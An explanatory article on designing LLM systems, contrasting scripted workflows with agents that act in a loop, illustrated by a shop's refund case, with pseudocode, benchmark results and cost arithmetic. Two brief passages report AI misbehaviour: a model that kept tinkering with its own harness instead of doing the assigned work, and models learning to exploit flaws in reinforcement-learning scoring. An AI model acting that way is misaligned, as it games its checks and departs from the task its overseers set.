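# Design of LLM-Based Agents: Scripted Workflows and Agents That Act in an Environment

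## What separates a workflow from an agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops. To have it do a job, such as answering a company's email or repairing a program, developers build other software around it in one of two main ways. In a workflow, a developer writes code in advance that fixes the order of model calls and tool uses. In an agent, the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, in a loop. Many products combine the two. The choice of design affects how much a system costs to run, how often it succeeds and how much a person can check before it acts.

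Customer service is a convenient test case. A customer writes to an online shop that an order arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The shop's system can look up orders, issue refunds and message staff. Shop policy allows automatic refunds of up to $100 within 30 days of the order, and staff decide anything beyond that. The message may leave out the order number or which of four items broke, and the system has only the customer's word that anything broke. With this information, the system has to reach an outcome that the policy permits.

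Developers could handle refund requests with either a workflow or an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide published in December 2024, uses them as an example for a workflow in which a first step sorts incoming queries and code sends each kind down its own path. The guide also presents customer support, including refunds, as a natural fit for agents, because a support case follows the course of a conversation but ends in a result the shop can measure.

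### The parts

Workflows and agents use the same parts. The smallest is the model call, in which software sends the model a prompt and gets text back. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides the prompt into a standing instruction about how to behave, information about the current circumstances (such as the conversation so far) and the task at hand. All of it has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account in one call. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its earlier request for a customer's order number can influence its next reply only if the software copies that exchange into the new prompt.

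An LLM can only produce text, as Weber points out, so developers give it tools for actions such as issuing a refund. The prompt describes the available functions, when each one applies and what details it needs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in those details. The surrounding software then runs the function, without having to expose credentials to the model, and can put the result into the prompt for another call to the model. Because ordinary code always handles the request, a developer can program it to reject a $90 refund that the model has requested.

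Workflows and agents both have a harness, the surrounding software that calls the model, runs the tools, keeps the records and enforces limits. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve. A new model can also break a harness that used to work. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Yegge (2026) reports that his harness for coding agents worked very well up to version 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude Opus but broke down with 4.7, which kept tinkering with the harness instead of doing real work. This is one programmer's experience, and he admits that the harness had other problems.

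The environment is everything outside the harness that the system can observe and change. For the shop, this means the order database, the payment service, the staff's inbox and the customer, whose next message depends on the system's last reply.

### Anthropic's definitions, two years on

People use "agent" to mean very different things. The programmer Simon Willison, recommending Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* in a blog post of the same name, complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. Weber found the terminology still unsettled in 2026. Some authors use "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, and Weber adopts this minimal sense. Others require tools, planning or some control over the flow of execution.

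Anthropic divides what it calls "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. Workflows are "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code ..." Agents are systems in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish the task. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026), a paper on optimising workflows automatically, makes a similar distinction. It describes workflows as breaking a task into a structured sequence of model and tool calls, and agents as deciding the next action from intermediate outcomes and feedback from the environment.

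According to Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*, Anthropic has since added an editor's note to the top of its guide, warning that much of the tooling has changed since December 2024 and referring readers to its account of how it built Claude Managed Agents, its managed service for running agents. In late November 2026, several YouTube channels announced that Anthropic had told developers to stop building agents, and some of them cited this note as support. Ganglani, a blogger who went back to the company's own posts, argues that the note means the guide's tooling information is dated, but that the distinction between workflows and agents still holds. That seems right, since Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), published the same month as the videos, covers a newer type of agent that runs indefinitely and still links to the 2024 guide for the underlying core loop.

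### The difference in symbols

A workflow is a program with model calls at fixed points. Write *x* for the customer's message and *M* for the model. A workflow with two model calls computes

y₁ = M(p₁(x)), then y₂ = M(p₂(x, y₁)),

where p₁ and p₂ are prompt templates that the developer wrote. Between the calls the code may test y₁ and branch, so different messages can take different routes. But the developer wrote every branch, and a colleague could print out the program and trace each route with a pencil before the first customer writes in.

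An agent is a rule for picking the next action from everything that has happened so far. Let o₀ be the customer's message, aₜ the action at step *t*, and oₜ₊₁ the observation that the environment returns after it. The history at step *t* is

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

The rule, which the literature calls a policy and writes as π, assigns a probability to each possible action given that history:

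π(aₜ | hₜ) = P(Aₜ = aₜ | Hₜ = hₜ).

The harness carries out the action drawn from this distribution, and the environment returns the observation oₜ₊₁. Both are added to the history, and the model chooses again. For example, if a₀ is a request to look up an order, o₁ might be the order record or an error because no such order exists. The model can choose a different a₁ in each case, even if no one wrote a branch for the error.

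This notation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies it to LLMs and also includes rewards in the history. The agent bases its actions on observations because it cannot see the true state of the environment. For example, an order record may show that a parcel arrived on Tuesday but not whether the vase inside is broken. Because π gives probabilities, the same history can lead to different actions on different runs, where a run is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

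A long history will not fit into the context window. To allow for this, *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a system for running automated processes from diagrams, uses a variant in which the agent chooses its action from the latest observation and a memory mₜ, so that aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ). After each step, the agent updates the memory with the rule mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ). Information that the rule drops can no longer affect the agent's choices.

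A workflow also has a policy in the mathematical sense of the formula, because any program that responds to its inputs computes its next step from what has happened so far. The two designs differ in where that policy is. In an LLM agent, according to the survey, π corresponds to the model's internal parameters. In a workflow, the policy is the source code, which uses the model's outputs as values. Developers can inspect source code line by line before releasing it. Nobody can yet read a model's parameters that way, so developers learn how an agent will behave mostly by running it.

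### An older idea of an agent

The loop of action and observation is much older than LLMs. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and acts on it over time, following its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. They concluded that a payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally affect what it reads later and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat does meet the definition, because it heats the room and then senses the warmer temperature. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, but conceded that their class of agents was probably too large to be useful without further requirements.

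"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (1996) treats flexibility, meaning that a system's actions are not scripted, as an optional property of agents. Anthropic's 2024 definition of an agent requires it. A script that ran all day, issued refunds and reread the order database after each one could well have counted as an agent in 1996, but under the 2024 definitions it is a workflow because its actions are scripted.

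### Three questions about control

Real systems fall between the extremes, so Weber treats autonomy as the degree of control a system leaves to the LLM. To place a system, it helps to ask who picks the next step, who sets the number of steps, and who decides when to stop. The last two questions can have different answers. For example, a model might divide a job into eight pieces, which sets the number of steps, while code ends the run once all eight results are in.

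| System | Who picks the next step? | Who sets the number of steps? | Who decides when to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain of model calls | Code | Code | Code |
| One model call drafts, another reviews, and the two repeat | Code | The reviewing model, through its verdicts | The reviewing model, or a cap in the code |
| A model divides the task among other model calls | The model defines the subtasks, code runs them | The model | Code, once it has the combined result |
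| Agent | The model | The model, up to a limit in the harness | The model, or the limit |

Experts disagree about how to classify the design in the third row. Anthropic calls it orchestrator-workers and lists it as a workflow, even though the central model works out the subtasks for each input. Weber cites authors who class it with the autonomous systems because an LLM determines how many calls the system makes. Both sides agree on how the design works, but Anthropic gives more weight to the code that surrounds the model calls, and the others to how the number of steps is determined.

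Newer designs make the distinction even less clear. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes that, as in a workflow, ordinary code should control execution and call the model only where a step needs reasoning. But when the model judges that a step needs more work, it can invoke a function that contains further model calls, so the full set of calls is determined only while the program runs. In *GraphFlow*, an agent chooses actions in a loop, but it can only retrieve, write or edit a diagram of a process, supply the diagram with data, and launch or schedule it. The software then runs the steps in the order set by the diagram, without consulting the agent about each one.

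Control can also pass from the model to a script partway through a job. *Dynamic workflows* (Vonk, 2026) describes a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the model writes a script that specifies which further agents start, in what order, and what happens to their answers. A separate program then runs the script. According to Vonk, the difference from ordinary use is that the script, once written, determines the next step, instead of the model deciding turn by turn.

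Few systems leave all three decisions entirely to the model. According to Anthropic's guide, developers commonly add stopping conditions to agents, such as a maximum number of iterations. For most purposes, the first question is enough to classify a system. If the model picks each next action based on what the environment has just returned, the system is an agent, even if the harness stops it after fifty steps.

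### From prompt chains to always-on agents

In 2022 developers began to build prompt chains, in which code passes the output of one model call into the prompt of the next. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in spring 2023, instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and let it choose its own next steps in a loop. It attracted enormous attention but often repeated steps without making progress. Scripted designs also developed, and InfoQ's *The Evolution of Agentic Harnesses* describes how simple but fragile linear chains gave way to graphs with branches, retries and validation, and then to harnesses that check a model's output by executing code. Meanwhile, agents became useful with very few tools. In late 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, using only a command line and a text editor, which was the best result at the time according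 to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*. By 2026 the coding agents of four major providers had converged on one architecture, which Weber describes as a loop of reasoning and tool calls that can delegate work to subagents. Yegge was by then teaching programmers to leave such agents working on large problems overnight. The always-on agents that Anthropic described in November 2026 continue across many sessions, but they are inactive most of the time and resume when a message, a timer or some other event triggers them. Anthropic attributes their revival to models with better judgement and to falling costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

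## Scripted workflows: code decides the order of steps

The developer of a workflow must decide in advance what happens after every model call, including calls that go wrong. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, describes this as treating the model as a good but unreliable subroutine inside a pipeline that engineers have verified. Most scripts combine a few basic patterns. Anthropic lists five, counting parallel subtasks and voting as one pattern.

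### The basic patterns

Prompt chaining splits a task into fixed steps, each working on the output of the one before. Between calls, code can test the intermediate output and stop the chain if the output fails. In one of Anthropic's examples, one call writes an outline, a check compares the outline with set criteria, and another call writes the document from the outline. Splitting the task makes each call easier, but the user waits longer. Chaining suits tasks that divide into the same steps every time. It can fail when an early step leaves out something that a later step needs, because the later call often has no other source.

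In routing, a model or an older, cheaper kind of classifier assigns the input to one of a fixed set of categories, and code sends it to the branch for that category, which has its own prompt and tools. Because the branches are separate, a developer can improve the prompt for refunds without making the answers to technical questions worse. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a production customer-service system that routes messages this way with seven labels. Its routing model also returns a rewritten search query and, where needed, a signal such as a request to hand the conversation to a person. Routing fits inputs that fall into distinct categories. A message that belongs to two categories, or to none, can still receive a single label, so that the later steps perform the wrong task.

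With parallel subtasks, code gives separate parts of a job to several model calls at once and combines their outputs. One call might answer a customer while another screens the customer's message for inappropriate content. According to Anthropic, this tends to work better than asking one call to do both. The parts have to be independent. If two calls each translate half of a contract, they may use different words for the same legal term, and code that only joins the halves will not detect the inconsistency.

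In voting, several calls each do the whole task, with the same prompt or different ones, and code counts the answers. The developer decides how many votes are needed. In a search for security flaws, one vote out of five may be enough to flag a piece of code, while removing a user's post may require four. Voting helps only to the extent that the calls make different mistakes, and the gain can be small. In the *CB-Orchestrator* experiments, majority voting raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 46.4% to 47.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

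A script can also run a writer and a reviewer in a loop. One model call writes a draft, a second judges it against stated criteria and returns comments, and the first revises until the reviewer approves or the code reaches its cap on rounds. Anthropic recommends this when a person's comments would clearly improve the draft and a model can provide similar comments. The loop fails if the reviewer cannot identify what is wrong, because it then approves bad drafts or requests pointless changes until the cap. The verdict is more reliable when code can test the draft by running it. *JudgeFlow* (2026), which searches for good workflows automatically, found a design of this type for short programming problems. The script generates a function, tests it repeatedly until it reaches a stopping condition, and sends a function that still fails to a refinement step.

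The remaining pattern, orchestrator-workers, is close to an agent because a central model, rather than the developer, decides on the subtasks. It suits jobs such as changing a large program, where nobody can predict how many files the change will affect. The drawback is that the developer cannot write a specific check for each subtask. Weber describes a variant, planner-executor, in which the workers report back and the planner revises its plan and delegates again until it has the desired result. This variant is an agent because the model chooses its next steps based on the results of the previous ones.

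### Holding the model to its role

Code cannot branch reliably on prose, so a script usually asks the model for a typed output, which is a set of named fields, each with a type and sometimes a list of permitted values. For the shop, the field "intent" might allow only "damaged", "late" and "other". Many model providers can now restrict generation so that the output always has the required format. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), turning this setting on for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 68.7% to 100%.

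Output in the right format can still have the wrong content. Li tested four models on turning 300 restaurant orders into structured data. The strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, produced the right format every time but the right order 81.3% of the time. Li graded strictly, counting a missing default size as a failure, but *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap across many more models. Even models that followed the required format more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the individual values wrong.

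Scripts therefore validate the output with ordinary code, which can check that an order number exists, that the order belongs to the customer who is writing, and that the fields agree with one another. As *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) points out, format restrictions cannot enforce checks across fields while the model is generating, so the script has to run them afterwards.

If validation fails, the script can call the model again and include the error message in the prompt. The developer has to limit the number of retries, or a model that repeats its mistake will keep the script running forever. The developer may also need to limit what a retry can change. In *Route Before Response*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a router for customer requests at a financial institution that allows one retry, in which the model may correct the format but may not pick a different service.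 If retries were unrestricted, the model could keep proposing services until one happened to satisfy the rules.

A script that finishes in seconds can track its progress by the line of code it has reached, but a refund case that waits two days for the customer to send an order number needs a separate record. Developers define explicit states, such as "awaiting order number", "approved" and "refunded", and list the permitted transitions between them. If the code pays only for cases in the "approved" state and moves each one to "refunded" as it pays, a second message about the same purchase cannot trigger a second payment. The model may suggest a transition, but the code rejects any that is not on the list.

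Some companies write their scripts in a special language that makes this structure visible. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes one used at PayPal, with explicit branches, loops and early exits. The language separates functions, which the script calls, from tools, which the model may choose to call. Before a script runs, the software checks it for unreachable steps, undefined variables and circular dependencies between steps.

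Finally, a script needs a default branch for cases its rules don't cover. When a request cannot go ahead, the router that Cao and colleagues built asks the customer for clarification, postpones the request, hands it to a person or rejects it. Developers cannot configure the router to carry out a request as its fallback.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much the rules contribute. They wrote 200 main test cases, modelled on real requests but with invented policies. A model that received no rules chose the right service in 94% of cases but reached the right final result in only 41%, mostly because it went ahead with requests it should have stopped. With the rules in code, the final result was right in 97.5% of cases. A single model call with the same rules in its prompt reached 95.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. On 40 pairs of requests that differed only in one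 recorded fact, such as whether the customer had permission, the prompt version got all 40 pairs right and the code version got 37. Most of the gain therefore came from stating the rules at all. The advantage of code is that the same proposal and the same records always lead to the same decision, and an engineer can look up which rule produced it.

### A refund script and two requests

The shop from the first section, which refunds up to $100 automatically within 30 days of the order, could handle damage claims like this:

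```
handle(message, customer):
    r = model(CLASSIFY, message)             # returns intent, order_id
    if not valid(r, customer):
        r = model(CLASSIFY, message, error)  # one retry
    if not valid(r, customer) or r.intent != "damaged":
        return pass_to_staff(message)        # default branch

    shipments = lookup(r.order_id)
    s = shipments[0]                         # take the first shipment

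    if s.price <= 100 and s.days_since_order <= 30:
        refund(r.order_id, s.price)
        outcome = "refunded", s.price
    else:
        pass_to_staff(message)
        outcome = "staff will decide"

    send(model(DRAFT_REPLY, outcome))
```

The model classifies the message and drafts the reply. It has no say over the money.

Suppose a customer writes that the lamp in order 5127 arrived smashed. The first call returns the intent "damaged" and the number 5127, and the code confirms that the order belongs to this customer. The lookup returns one shipment, a $40 lamp ordered nine days ago. The order meets both conditions for a refund, so the code refunds $40, and the second call drafts an apology that mentions the amount. If the lamp had cost $140, the code would have sent the case to staff, however persuasive the message was.

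Another customer ordered a $60 lamp and a $30 vase, which the warehouse shipped separately. She writes that the vase in order 5133 is broken but the lamp is fine. The classification is again correct, but the lookup returns two shipments, with the lamp first. The script reads `shipments[0]`, the first shipment, because its author had only seen orders with one. It therefore refunds $60 for the intact lamp, and the reply confirms the payment.

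Every check has passed. The order belongs to the customer, $60 is below the limit, the payment succeeded, and the log shows a normal run. But she received $30 too much and has little reason to write back. If the lamp had cost $15, she would have received too little and would probably have complained, so a shop that relies on complaints to find errors will mostly miss those in the customer's favour. An order with no shipments would have been easier to notice, because the same line of code would have crashed in most programming languages.

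The default branch didn't catch the error because it covers unexpected messages, not unexpected lookup results. One more line that sent every order with more than one shipment to staff would have prevented the wrong refund. To pick the right shipment automatically, the author would also have to change the first step. Its output has no field for the damaged item, so the word "vase" was lost before the lookup.

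Li's restaurant test includes a close parallel within a single model call. A customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen3-30B returned a correctly formatted order with avocado in both bowls. Even GPT-OSS 120B got orders of this kind exactly right only 70% of the time.

### Failures typical of scripts

**Unforeseen inputs.** A default branch makes some of these visible. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a deployed smartwatch voice assistant for elderly and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The assistant used a conventional classifier instead of an LLM, but it routed requests in the same way, sending them to the default branch when the classifier's confidence was too low. Over six months, this happened to 6–7% of requests. Of 3,030 distinct utterances collected from the default branch, about 71% were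 not meant for the assistant at all, such as background speech, and 3% asked for things it could not do. The other 24% were clear requests for things it could do. The default branch therefore kept the assistant from acting on noise, but also turned away people it could have helped. The breakdown counts each distinct utterance once, so its percentages are not shares of traffic. It also leaves out every input that, like the order with two shipments, went down an ordinary branch and produced a wrong result.

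**Misrouting.** *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) notes that companies keep realistic routing logs confidential, so it is hard to find out how often deployed systems send a request down the wrong branch. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, five of the 200 main cases ended in a wrong final result, four of them because the model confused two similar services, account analysis and information lookup. The model chose the wrong service in five other cases, but a rule stopped or redirected those requests and the final result was correct. A team that measures only final results will therefore underestimate its router's error rate, and may discover the hidden errors when it relaxes a rule.

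**Facts lost between steps.** *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the kind of loss seen in the missing vase example. It had 21 open models solve mathematics problems in a chain of calls. In one version, each later call saw only the previous call's output, and in the other it also saw the original problem. The largest difference was for Google's Gemma 3 12B in a chain of four calls, which solved 15% of the problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%, more than either version of the chain.

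The wording of one instruction can account for much of the loss. In a shorter chain, a step told to list "the numerical quantities given" left out how those quantities were related, and the same Gemma model lost 36.5 percentage points. When the researchers told the step to keep "every relationship stated between them" as well, the loss fell to 7 points. They also tested showing the original problem again to only one later call. On all seven models in this test, showing it to the call right after the step that drops information worked better than showing it to that step itself. All the models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may write better notes for the next step. The problem persists in newer small models, such as Gemma 4 12B, which lost 37 points. A simple precaution for the shop is to pass the customer's message to every later model call.

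**Early errors carry forward.** A wrong fact can do more damage than a missing one, because later steps build on it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures in its pipelines to a flawed plan in the first step. As the planner, OpenAI's GPT-4o introduced an error in 11% of cases on one dataset and in 40% on the hardest.

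*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed such errors through a pipeline of four model calls that play a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer of financial reports. The study planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output. The analyst can turn a wrong cost figure into a growth rate, which the writer can turn into a story about supply chains. The reviewer, which has no access to the source documents, can then approve the story because it is consistent. Without any checks, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks after every step reduced it to 16.2%.

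The comparison overstates the importance of timing, since the earlier checks also passed corrections on, while the check at the end could only report errors. The checks also matched numbers against reference data, which a working pipeline may not have. The results for the individual checks are more informative. The check after the first step caught 75.4% of the errors, and the one after the third caught 10.7%, because by then the figures had been worked into prose. A developer who can include only one check should put it early.

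**Scripts tuned to one model.** Providers retire models, and a script's prompts and parsing code may depend on how the retired model behaved. Tursio, a company that makes search software for business databases, uses about 33 model calls to answer a question. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, the model the software was built on. The same prompts passed 98% of tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and left out filters that the old one had inferred. GPT-4.5-preview also returned remarks such as "could not find" where the next step expected data, and its formatting errors broke the parser. With more explicit prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio had a year to move off GPT-4-32k, but OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview.

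Not every replacement goes this way. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering service at the software company Verint that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has to replace a retiring model roughly every 12 months. When it tested successors to Claude 3 Haiku, it immediately dropped two because they could not reliably produce the XML format that the product requires, and a third needed extra examples in the prompt. The old prompt otherwise worked surprisingly well. None of the rewritten prompts that Casey and colleagues tried was clearly better, and most of the remaining candidates answered more accurately than the model they would replace.

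## Agents in an environment: the model chooses each action

The refund script paid for the wrong item because its author had not foreseen an order with two shipments. The code that runs an agent is a general loop that does not mention shipments. The same few lines can handle refunds, repair software or fill in a visa form, depending on the instructions and tools the developer supplies.

### The loop

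```
run(task, tools, limits):
    log = [task]
    loop:
        prompt = assemble(INSTRUCTIONS, tools, log)  # must fit the context window
        reply = model(prompt)
        log.append(reply)

        if reply has no tool calls:                  # the model has finished
            return reply.text

        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            if permitted(call):
                result = execute(call)
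            else:
                result = explain_error(call)
            log.append(result)

        if steps(log) >= limits.steps or cost(log) >= limits.cost:
            return hand_over(log)                    # to a person
```

The harness first assembles the context from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the log of the run so far (the history hₜ from the first section). The model then replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The harness checks each call, runs it and appends the result to the log, so that the next prompt includes it. Some harnesses ask a person to approve certain calls before running them. The harness also logs error messages, so the model can respond to them.

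The run ends when the model replies without a tool call or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. In a conversation, the harness would send the model's text to the customer and resume the loop when she answers.

Developers used to write this loop themselves. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the company's API in 2023 returned one model turn per request, and the developer's software had to do the rest. Anthropic later released the loop from its coding agent, Claude Code, as a toolkit, and now also runs the loop for customers on its own servers.

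### ReAct and what has changed since

The usual reference for the loop is a method called ReAct, short for "reason and act". Earlier research mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasons step by step but cannot look anything up. Other systems had a model choose actions without writing down any reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had one model alternate between reasoning and acting. It built on Inner Monologue, a robot planner from earlier the same year that already fed observations back to a language model.

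Formally, they enlarged the set of actions. If A is the set of actions that affect the environment and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, the model chooses from

Â = A ∪ L.

An action from L is a "thought". It changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation, but it stays in the context, where it can guide later choices. The model might use a thought to break a goal into parts, note which parts are complete or explain why the last search failed.

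Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, each showing a person's thoughts and actions and the resulting observations, and the model continued the pattern. To answer questions, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

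| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia pages) | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| Fever (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop (buying a product that meets a description) | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The gains were largest where the model had to act many times. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57%, and even its worst prompt (48%) beat the best acting-only prompt. An earlier system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task reached 37%. On WebShop, human experts still did much better, at 59.6%.

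On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues read 200 answers by hand and found that invented facts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. The best score, 35.1%, came from a combination that tried ReAct first and took a majority vote among reasoning-only answers if ReAct found no answer within seven steps.

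The thoughts may not have caused the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts on tasks such as ALFWorld and attributed the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. The ReAct scores therefore show that a language model can work in a loop, but they are weaker evidence about why it succeeds.

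That dispute matters less now because current models do not need worked examples to learn the loop. Yao and colleagues had already trained the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, on 3,000 successful runs, and it beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter version. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, which is now central to how developers build agents.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task in an environment many times, and a checker scores each run. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to raise the average score:

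J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a run produced by the policy π_θ and R(τ) is its score.

Training on scored runs makes actions from high-scoring runs more probable in similar situations and actions from low-scoring runs less probable. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action at each step, but the method needs environments that software can reset and tests that software can score. A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

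Developers often train specialised models for operating computers in large numbers of automatically checkable environments that they generate, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of such agents. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits reinforcement learning, among other things, and mentions targeted training for professional environments.

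### The order with two shipments

Suppose the shop replaces its refund script with an agent. The instructions state the refund policy, and the model has four tools, which look up an order, list the items in a shipment, pay a refund and pass the case to staff. Before paying, the harness checks the order's owner, amount and age in ordinary code, as the script did. The same customer writes that the vase in order 5133 is broken but the lamp is fine. A run might go like this:

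| Model call | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lookup_order(5133)` | Two shipments: 5133-1, $60, and 5133-2, $30. Ordered nine days ago. |
| 2 | `list_items(5133)` | Error: this order has two shipments. Give a shipment number. |
| 3 | `list_items(5133-1)` and `list_items(5133-2)` | 5133-1: one lamp. 5133-2: one vase. |
| 4 | `refund(5133, 30)` | Paid. |
| 5 | A message to the customer confirming a $30 refund for the vase | The run ends. |

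The model handled an order with two shipments even though nobody had written a branch for that case. The lookup returned both shipments, and the customer's message was still in the context, so the model could match the word "vase" to the right one. The second call was a mistake, but the model used the error message to see what was missing and corrected it in the next call.

Whether the agent recovers from a mistake depends on the information the environment returns. If the lookup tool returned only the first shipment, the agent would probably make the same mistake as the script. If the model requested $60, the harness would allow the payment and return the same word, "Paid", so nothing would prompt a correction. The model's choices are also probabilistic, so another run on the same message could fail even though this one succeeded.

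The agent needed five model calls where the script needed two. It also read more text on each call, because the harness sends the log again every time. Suppose the first prompt has *p* tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and each step adds *d* more. Over *n* calls, the model then reads

np + d · n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

If each call includes the 2,000-token prompt and 300 tokens from every earlier step, the model processes 13,000 input tokens over five calls and almost 1.7 million over a hundred, about 130 times as many.

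Providers reduce this cost by caching text that the model has already processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, lists input tokens at $8 per million and tokens read from the cache at $0.20 per million. At those prices, caching would cut the input cost of the hundred-call run from more than $13 to less than $1, as long as the harness only adds to the end of the prompt.

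In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured how many more tasks a model can solve for this extra expense. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, 300 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. When software retrieved the relevant files and the model wrote a fix in one go, the model solved 2.7% of the tasks, at an average cost of $0.13 per successful attempt. When the same model worked in a loop, it solved 18%, at $1.67 per successful attempt.

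On a larger set of 2,294 tasks, just over half of the runs included at least one edit that the harness rejected as faulty. The agent's attempts to make an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. The feedback helped, but further errors were likely after the first.

### How the agent reaches its environment

A developer can give an agent access to its environment in three main ways. Function calls, like those in the refund example, are the narrowest, because the agent can do only what the developer has written a function for.

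A shell, the text interface programmers use to control a computer, is much broader. With it, a model can search files, install programs, and write and run its own code. It can also combine commands in ways that no developer planned, which makes each command harder for the harness to evaluate before it runs. Developers therefore usually confine the shell to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's actions can affect.

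With the third kind of access, the model receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. It can use almost any software made for people, including programs it couldn't operate any other way, but it usually needs many more steps because it has to find each button and check whether the click worked.

#### The SWE-agent experiments

The details of an interface can change the results considerably, even with the same model and tasks. Yang and colleagues argued that language models are a new kind of user and need software built for them, just as programmers benefit from a good editor. They replaced the plain shell with a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The edit command replaced a range of lines in one step, displayed the result and rejected changes that introduced syntax errors. They then changed one part of the interface at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo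 on the 300 tasks.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier results stay in the context in full | 15.0% |
| Plain shell only | 11.0% |

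Yang and colleagues found that a search design convenient for people worked badly for the model. They modelled one version on the search in ordinary editors, where the user steps through the matches one by one. It did worse than having no search commands at all. A person would have skimmed the matches and stopped, but the agent tended to step through every one and used up its budget or its context window. The best version listed the matches compactly and asked for a narrower query when there were more than 50.

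With 300 tasks, a gap of three percentage points is nine tasks, so the smaller differences could be partly chance. The drop of almost eight points without the edit command is more convincing. Without that command, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use an awkward text-replacement tool, and neither showed what had changed.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it built an agent for software tasks, and it spent more time improving the tools than the main prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths, such as `tests/run.py`, after the agent moved to another folder, because the file that such a path refers to depends on the agent's current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and refer to the same place from any folder. According to the company, the model then used the tool flawlessly.

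The shop could make a similar change by having its refund tool take a shipment number instead of an amount and look up the price itself. The model could then no longer refund $60 for a $30 vase by entering the wrong amount, though it could still choose the wrong shipment.

Anthropic's guide also warns against formats that are hard for a model to write. For example, a common format for code changes begins with the number of lines that will change, so the model has to know the length of its edit before writing it. The guide advises developers to keep formats close to text found naturally on the internet and to give the model room to reason before it answers.

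#### Does the interface still matter?

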